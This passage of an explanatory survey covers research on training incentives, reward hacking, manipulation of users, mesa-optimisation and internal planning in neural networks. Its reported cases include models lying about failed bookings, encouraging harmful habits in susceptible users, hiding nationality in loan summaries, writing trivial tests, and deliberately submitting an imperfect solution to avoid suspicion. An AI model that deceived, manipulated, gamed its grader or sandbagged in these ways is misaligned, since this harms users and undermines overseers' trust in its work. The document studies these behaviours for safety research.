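*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs, as when a news recommender alters what its readers like. Krueger and colleagues wanted a game so simple that a learner would almost certainly exploit such an effect if its training favoured doing so.

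In one game, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It can cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous moves.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting now earns half a point more than cooperating, whatever the learner did last time. But cooperating now raises the next reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the training algorithm to count only the present reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect. Regular cooperation would mean it was giving up present reward for future reward.

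With ordinary training, the learners hardly ever cooperated. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as how fast each learner adapts. Large populations then often cooperated, although the rewards and each learner's one-step rule had not changed.

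A short calculation explains the reversal. Let p be the probability that a learner cooperates now, and q the probability that it cooperated last time. Its expected reward is

q − p/2 − 1/2.

Let p be the probability that the learner cooperates now, and q the probability that it cooperated on the previous step. Training inside the learner treats q as fixed, so it can raise the expected reward only by lowering p. The outer loop compares complete learners, and a learner that tends to cooperate now probably did so on the previous step too. If p equals q, the expected reward is (p − 1)/2, which rises with p, so the outer loop can favor cooperation.

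This is an almost pure case of implicit consequentialism in the selection sense. Each learner is one number that sets its probability of defecting, so it could not represent the next step or plan for it. Larger populations and more frequent selection made cooperation more common, and the effect appeared even when the outer loop selected after every step.

The correlation between present and past moves can also lead a learner to cooperate without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, and again counted only the present reward. In three of five runs, the learner went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Since it usually repeats its last move, much of its experience of cooperating comes from steps that follow cooperation, which makes its estimate of the reward for cooperating too high. Counting only immediate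 rewards therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

To remedy this, they gave each learner its own copy of the game and moved every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so cooperators no longer outscore defectors. This reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most cases, but with ten learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

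Swapping did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation. Seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers became less likely to return if the top article didn't interest them. Adding the outer loop made the recommenders more accurate and made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a system has to be fairly good at its task before selection can favor this kind of influence.

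Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the result can't show how much real recommenders change people. Their outer loop also selected among recommenders every ten steps, far more often than a company replaces its products. But the experiments do show that a developer can leave the score unchanged, add a routine way of choosing between models, and get behaviour that the original training had avoided.

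### Language models and susceptible users

Because a language model can read about the person it is dealing with, training can select for a much wider range of behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made nearly all of its replies unproblematic. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, then trained the model to produce more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones.

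In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and tended to give low ratings when the model admitted it. After training, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, acted as if it hadn't tried yet, or suggested that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users discussed problems such as drinking or gambling as they might with a therapist. When every user gave high ratings for encouraging these habits, the model learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

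Real users vary, so Williams and colleagues made most of their simulated users prefer sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their profiles and encouraged them, while giving the others sound advice. Such a small minority is enough because treating them differently doesn't lower the ratings from the other 98%. Suppose each user gives 1 to the kind of reply they prefer and 0 to the other kind. Sound advice for everyone averages 0.98 and encouragement for everyone averages 0.02, but a model that gives each user what they prefer averages 1.

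In its replies to two nearly identical users with different character traits, the same model encouraged only the more suggestible one. This targeting also emerged when susceptible users' profiles didn't describe them as gullible.

This makes the harm difficult to find by testing a model on average users. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and for telling people what they want to hear. Mixing in safety data improved these scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when 75% of the training data was safety data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more, though not reliably. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model discouraged people from travelling instead.

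It is less clear whether the model was aiming at high ratings. Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private reasoning before its replies, although they had not used such reasoning in training. In this reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, and only rarely gave an openly harmful motive. This is consistent with training on ratings having selected a habit that the model then rationalised. But written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches its answer, so the model could still have been aiming at high ratings without saying so.

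All the users were simulated, and the researchers describe one of their settings as unrealistic. They point to a separate, lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues in which language models learned to mislead human evaluators. The main experiments also covered only one or two exchanges per conversation. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm, so the results provide little evidence about slow manipulation over weeks.

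### MONA's separation of foresight from reward

Even the most short-sighted training would not eliminate a manipulative reply that earns an immediate high rating. Other kinds of reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend) depend on an early step that increases reward later. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent these longer schemes without requiring anyone to recognise them.

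Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action a in a situation s to maximise

r(s, a) + the expected sum of later rewards.

MONA instead maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still take steps that are useful only in the long run, but training strengthens them because the overseer expects them to help, not because they later turned out to raise the score.

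#### The three environments

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. Another copy of Gemini checked whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The model then earned a reward based on how many of its own tests its code passed.

The reward for good tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for passing them. Suppose a varied set of tests and a trivial set are both entirely correct, and the model's code would pass 60% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring minor penalties, ordinary training gives the varied set 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the trivial set 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so it favours trivial tests. MONA gives each set 0.1 because it doesn't count the later reward when training the test-writing step.

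After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote more varied tests and sorted the list. It scored lower on the reward measured in training but better on held-out tests. Neither reward counted test coverage, so the variety probably came from habits the model had before this training, which MONA gave it no incentive to abandon.

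The second environment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised references to nationality. The researchers constructed the "correct" decisions so that nationality predicted them perfectly, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted 70% of them. The model received 1 point for matching the "correct" decision and −1 for not matching it, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

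Ordinary training exceeded 0.4, and MONA reached about 0.4. The monitor gave each a negligible penalty at most. The ordinary model had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced this model's performance but did not affect the MONA model's, which confirms that nationality was affecting the ordinary model's decisions.

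The monitor mattered less than one might expect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this determined which strategies training could strengthen.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers wanted it to deliver one box, after which a camera would see the box and end the episode. But each box earned a point, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could deliver both. Each step cost 0.01 points and an episode lasted at most 50 steps, so two boxes earned at least 1.5 points while one earned at most 1. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The agent trained with MONA, which received approval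 based on the intended behaviour, did not. In another experiment, MONA training removed the behaviour from an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training.

Ordinary training doesn't always find a profitable scheme, however. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders sometimes tried to coordinate, and earned more when they did, but they always went back to bidding competitively. The researchers suspected a problem with the learning set-up and left the game out of their main results.

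#### Costs and remaining openings

MONA's agents will not learn strategies that the overseer can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Christiano wanted a scalable technique to keep this kind of performance gap small.

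The gap depends on the quality of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect approval leads to the best possible policy. If approval reflects the results an expert would get by taking over after the agent's next action, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step. In January 2025 the researchers nevertheless advised against using MONA on current systems, because they considered better monitoring sufficient for those systems.

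They also prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence all of its later rewards, whereas MONA limits that incentive to present rewards. This result formalises Christiano's claim that an approval-directed agent has no reason to flatter its overseer today for the sake of better ratings tomorrow. The agent still has a reason to make today's action look better than it is. In the programming environment, for example, MONA would not stop a model from writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers must therefore choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

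The overseer must also not base approval on what happens next. In one variation of the loan experiment, the researchers rewarded each summary according to the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to that model, and the hack returned. Prediction markets could cause the same problem if traders noticed the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score. The overseer might then approve the summary because of the forecast, without anyone mentioning that the summary broke the rules.

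#### How far MONA tests approval direction

Farquhar and colleagues describe Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea, which they formalise and partly test. In Christiano's proposal, the overseer, Hugh, rates every action, but in both language model environments the final step still earned a reward for its outcome, such as passing tests. The approval for earlier steps came from a language model following fixed instructions. In the grid environment, it came from a calculation that already contained the right behaviour. The experiments therefore support the claim that blocking later rewards can remove a scheme that depends on them. They don't show whether a real overseer could supply enough foresight for a six-month project.

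The MONA results also don't show that an agent trained this way has no goals of its own. MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model could still pursue one because of a disposition it acquired elsewhere. The incentive isn't always removed, either, since an agent may stumble on the first half of a scheme because that step happens to earn immediate approval.

Later work on the grid suggests that good approval is hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used the original project's released data to confirm that ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of cases and MONA with perfect approval in none. It then replaced perfect approval with approval learned by a model. The best version again produced no hacking, but the agent did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The lack of hacking is weak evidence of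 safety when the agent usually achieves nothing. These were small pilot runs, so more training might close much of the gap, and they didn't include the language model environments.

### When the score becomes the aim

As long as the score rewards what the developers want, a habit that happens to score well looks the same as a deliberate attempt to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

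The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on a different set of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing tasks and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. A model that follows the grader and a model that follows the leadership will therefore change their behaviour in opposite directions. The researchers don't put the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such a prompt as a test and may then choose what the testers seem to want.

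Højmark and colleagues tested two snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken during its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each snapshot broke it.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
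|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even without the documents. When its documents described a grader that rewards honesty, it almost never broke the promise, even though they also described the leadership as preferring finished work.

A later snapshot might simply absorb documents more thoroughly, so the researchers addressed this with 14 coding evaluations and harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models on average increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Their preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. However, the trend varied between tasks, and all the snapshots came from one training run.

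A second comparison changed the training more directly. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating versions. Training that rewarded one kind of cheating had apparently made the models more responsive to graders in general.

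This resembles the test for explicit consequentialism in which the environment is changed. The documents changed what the model believed about the grader, and its behaviour changed accordingly before the new behaviour had been rewarded. A habit of finishing tasks would have continued whatever the grader rewarded. So by the late snapshot, the model had come, at least partly, to represent what training selected for and to use it in deciding.

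That is still not fully explicit consequentialism, because a model might have learned to do whatever graders prefer without predicting that this leads to reward. Stronger evidence would be a model looking for new ways to influence the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's account of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. This involves predicting how a checker would react and acting accordingly, but it is a single case and relies on the model's stated reasoning.

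The measurement also can't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* examines the first possibility in detail, along with related aims such as wanting developers to keep deploying the system. It argues that training could plausibly produce such aims because they are simple and work well across many tasks. Adding training tasks may not remove them, since a model that correctly anticipates each grader will do well on the new tasks too.

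Redwood Research considers these systems safer in some respects than a system with a fixed long-term plan. A model that pursues only reward for its current task has little reason to help other copies, and might report their misbehaviour if that earned a reward. But the quality of its work would be limited by how well people could check it. If asked to assess the safety of a new AI system, it might produce a document that satisfies every reviewer and misses the main danger. That document could greatly affect the designers' decisions, even though the model's output was as narrow as they intended.

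The author also warns that short-sighted aims may not last. One copy of a model might take up a more ambitious goal, perhaps because its task is unusually ambitious, and pass it to others through shared memory. The author calls much of this speculative, and gives the example of a period when Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "Mecha-Hitler". In that case a persona spread between conversations, which is much easier than getting many copies to pursue the same long-term goal.

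## Evidence of planning inside trained networks

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a trained system is repeating what scored well or predicting what will happen, but looking inside the network sometimes does. If training that rewards only results produces a network that plans, implicit consequentialism in the selection sense has led to the explicit kind. Such a network might keep pursuing an outcome in situations that training never covered.

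### Why training might produce a planner

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* proposes that heavy optimisation of a flexible system can turn the system itself into an optimiser, as natural selection did when it produced human brains. The article calls such an optimiser a daemon. To avoid daemons, at least one of these conditions must hold wherever optimisation takes place:

- the optimisation is too weak to create one,
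- the system under optimisation is too simple to contain one,
- the AI doing the optimising understands the danger well enough to avoid it, or
- anything it creates that can reason shares all of its goals and safety properties.

According to Arbital, optimisation seemed too weak to create daemons in any system of the time, although nobody could be sure.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) replaced the term "daemon" with "mesa-optimiser", partly because the older word suggested something too human. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser under this definition because its designer did the searching.

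Training is also an optimiser, because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. The objective it uses to select a network may differ from the one the network uses to select actions. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would score perfectly. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that seeks red things would still navigate skilfully, but it would go to the red objects instead of the doors.

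Hubinger and colleagues expect learned optimisers mainly where a system faces very varied situations, and support this with a simple model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Training supplies a total amount of optimisation P, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can use this to tune the system for each situation in advance, or to build a search procedure that contributes x bits afresh every time and costs f(x) bits to build. Each situation then gets

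(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, each situation gets a smaller share of the tuning, while search contributes the same amount. One illustration uses P = 10,000 and an invented cost f(x) = x².

| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits per situation from tuning alone | Best amount of search (x) | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

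In Hubinger and colleagues' model, training gains little from building search when there are 10 kinds of situation, but does best by putting all its optimization power into search when there are 1,000. They acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

They list several other influences on whether training produces search. A general search procedure is shorter to describe than a separate answer for every case, so training methods biased towards simple solutions should favour it. Memory makes search more useful because the system can reuse intermediate results. Tasks that involve predicting people also favour search, since people plan. But search takes time, so a penalty on running time discourages it. Gradient descent may also fail to find a search procedure, because it improves a network in small steps and a partial one may be useless.

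In 2019, some researchers thought that producing a learned optimiser in an existing system would probably require an artificial set-up. They also guessed that a simple reinforcement learner could play chess well only if it learned something like a tree search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone. The network chooses a move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

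The researchers first looked for future moves with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. Their probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move, the player's response to the opponent's reply, would land. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random parameters reached only 15%, so most of the accuracy came from what Leela had learned rather than from the probe's own training.

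A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, even though the model does no planning. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and observe the effect on its output.

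Jenner and colleagues did this with a method called activation patching. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The researchers

1. made a copy of the board with one small difference that changes the best move,
2. ran the network on both boards,
3. copied one square's activations at one layer from the altered board into the network's processing of the original, and
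4. measured how much less probable the correct first move became.

In the middle layers, changing h4 had a large effect, although the rook would not land there until the third move. Across all the puzzles, changing the third move's landing square at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the average effect was equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

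If the network is looking ahead, information about the third move must also reach its decision about the first. Jenner and colleagues found a connection in one of the later layers that often carries this information. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing that connection reduced the probability the network gave the correct move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Removing the other 4,095 connections in the same attention head had a much smaller effect.

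These results come from about 22,500 difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't, so the network may rely on simpler rules in ordinary positions. They are also a poor test of whether planning can appear without being trained for, because Leela's network learned to imitate the results of an earlier model's search, which is itself a form of planning.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, though the signal for the seventh was weak. He also found evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. Disturbing the squares important to one line often made it choose another. The results varied considerably with the type of position.

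Leela doesn't always act on what its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead was working normally in these cases. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move. When the researchers adjusted its activations to put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

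Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions. One network can therefore contain both explicit look-ahead and habits left by selection, and the habits can override the look-ahead. So a system may be capable of more planning than its outputs show.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Sokoban is a better test of whether a network can learn to plan without being designed to. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

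In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents by reinforcement learning without giving them a model of the game or a search procedure. Their best network processes the board three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. It solved 99% of the test levels, while another network with built-in machinery for simulating the future solved 84%. It also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This looks like planning, but a complicated set of habits might produce the same behavior.

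In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of an agent of this design. They trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent appeared to start with an obvious route and switch to a longer one when the first proved impassable.

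The researchers then edited the agent's plans in 200 levels they had built. In each level, the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and would normally take the short one. They added patterns to its activations: on the short path, the pattern that the probe associated with never stepping on a square, and at the start of the long path, the pattern for moving in that direction. The agent took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded about 30% of the time. Similar edits to the route planned for a box succeeded in 56 to 81% of cases, compared with 4 to 32% for random patterns.

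Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 more rounds of processing. Over those rounds, the plans that the probes decoded predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only after its plans had become clear enough for the probes to decode.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of extra time appeared within 70 million training steps. The benefit then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve those without the extra time.

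#### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm. The network has several internal maps of the board for each direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box there will go in that direction. The network builds a plan in roughly this way:

1. It marks short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
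2. Its learned weights extend each piece square by square, which requires them to encode where a move in each direction leads.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which can spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where different directions compete for the same square, the strongest suppresses the others.

Erasing what these maps had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the network's other maps. The researchers also used their findings to improve the agent. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4.

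The network comes close to meeting Arbital's four requirements for consequentialist reasoning, because it predicts where moves lead, searches for routes, favours some over others and outputs the next move of the chosen route. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. If they are right, Guez and colleagues had published the design of a mesa-optimiser a few months before Hubinger and colleagues described the idea.

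The claim seems reasonable to me, but Hubinger's definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and this network's preferences come partly from the way its paths grow. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, yet the values on its maps don't record path length. It usually takes the shorter path because that one connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two paths. Its internal standard therefore differs from the reward it was trained on, although the difference is harmless here.

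### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its initial training rewards only accurate prediction of the next token. It could still benefit from choosing a later word first, because that word may determine what should come before it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, the model continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". An internal representation of "rabbit" influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers altered such representations, both changed.

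Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that later word.

In the simplest test, five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Disabling the internal features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely, while amplifying them made it more likely. The features also existed in models that often failed the test, which suggests the mechanism develops before it works reliably.

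The evidence from couplets was weaker. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen changed its internal representation of the rhyme sound, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme did not make that rhyme any more likely than the original words did. The models typically began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme sound near the end. The largest model sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", but seldom planned a whole line.

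Two other studies from 2026 also found that planning increases with model size. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some evidence of planning even in the smallest models tested, and shows that altering activations can change a planned rhyme or answer. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared how well probes at the line break and probes just after the start of the second line could predict the coming rhyme. In the Gemma-3 family, the advantage at the line break rose from 0.11 in a model with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in one with 27 billion. A probe result like this is consistent with planning but can't establish backward planning.

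Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary text training puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a", training supplies the correct "an" for it to continue from. But in some forms of reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning ahead helps more. They didn't test this. If they are right, the reinforcement learning that developers now use to build agents should strengthen internal planning. These agents also plan openly in written reasoning, so a lack of long-range internal plans in small models is limited reassurance about what larger systems can do.

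### What the plans are about

The Sokoban agent's plans are directions on a grid. Its learned weights encode what happens when a box moves one square, but nothing in them corresponds to the computer it runs on or the people who might switch it off, so it has no way to plan around them. The couplet models likewise plan for a word to appear in the text. None of these studies tested whether a model chose that word for its effect on a reader, which would be a goal about the world. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures extend to the real world, and none of these networks has been shown to be one.

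The Sokoban result weakens one argument for narrow tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that restricting training to narrow tasks, as in Drexler's collection of services, might make learned optimisers less likely. Pushing four boxes onto four targets is a very narrow task, yet training on it produced a planner. Their model helps explain why, since even a narrow game can contain an enormous number of different levels, which makes N large. In this case, the narrow task limited what the network could plan about but didn't prevent it from planning.

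A language model can plan with many more concepts, because its training text describes people, money and computers. As with the world-model theorem, a system's knowledge of what actions lead to doesn't show that it uses that knowledge to pursue anything. But the model has concepts for things outside its assigned task, so a developer can't rely on a lack of them to keep its plans within that task.

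Finding such a goal would also be harder than finding a planned rhyme. The chess and Sokoban researchers could look for plans on particular squares, and the rhyme researchers knew where each line would end. A hidden goal might influence many outputs without determining any single word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, and tracing which internal features caused it. They note that researchers have done little of this.

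## Tests of whether language models pursue consistent ends

Because a goal about the wider world would be hard to find inside a network, many researchers look for one in language models' behavior. A model that steered its outputs toward such a goal would need to have a fairly stable ranking of outcomes and act on it. Current models do much better on tests of whether they have such a ranking than on tests of whether they act on it.

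### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence for stable rankings comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and had each model choose the one it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the question with the options in both orders to estimate how often a model would choose one outcome over the other.

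They then fitted a utility function to these choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers tested each fitted function on comparisons they had not used to fit it.

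These predictions became more accurate as models grew. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. A model that chose at random between the options in each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cyclic. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves.

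Two further tests are closer to consequentialist reasoning. In one, models compared two situations that could each lead to a good or a bad ending. The chance of the good ending was 70% from the first situation and 20% from the second. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a model that values the situations only as means should value them at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities. In the other, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

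Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. More reassuringly, larger models generally gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI gained more coercive power.

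### Wording, order and competing rankings

One criticism is that such choices shift with the order of the options and the wording of the question. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives each option 50%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, but a sceptic could equally interpret it as a habit of answering "A" regardless of the outcomes.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, checked whether wording and order account for inconsistent choices. They tested seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B, on four kinds of comparison: the populations of American cities, the half-lives of isotopes, the funniness of jokes, and whom a runaway car should hit. Every model remained inconsistent on every task even when the researchers held the wording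 and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

They suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each of which is consistent by itself. Suppose a model answers each question from one of these three rankings, chosen at random:

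- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. In the car dilemmas, the best fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of almost five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. If this explanation is right, a model could favour different outcomes in different conversations, and its average ranking might not describe its preferences in any of them.

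But several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. It also took almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which have only one correct order. Patchy knowledge seems a more likely cause there, and something similar could be happening in the moral dilemmas.

The conflict with *Utility Engineering* is also smaller than it looks. Chawla and colleagues mostly used smaller models, and their test is stricter than looking for cycles. If a model prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, it must prefer A to C at least 60% of the time to pass. The test also assumes that every item's utility is equally noisy, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ. If A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A has a variance of 99.5 while the others have 0.5, the formula gives 54% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 58% for A over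 C. These figures fail the test because 58% is below 84%, even though one utility function produced all three. However, that function could not produce a cycle like the one with the athlete.

Consistency also matters when a model estimates what somebody else wants, as Christiano's act-based agents would have to. If a model estimates that a person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, it should also estimate that £10 would compensate them for swapping the first for the second. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested relationships like this and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such judgements. An agent that acted on them might therefore serve its user differently depending on which question its designers used to learn the user's preferences.

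### Whether models act on their rankings

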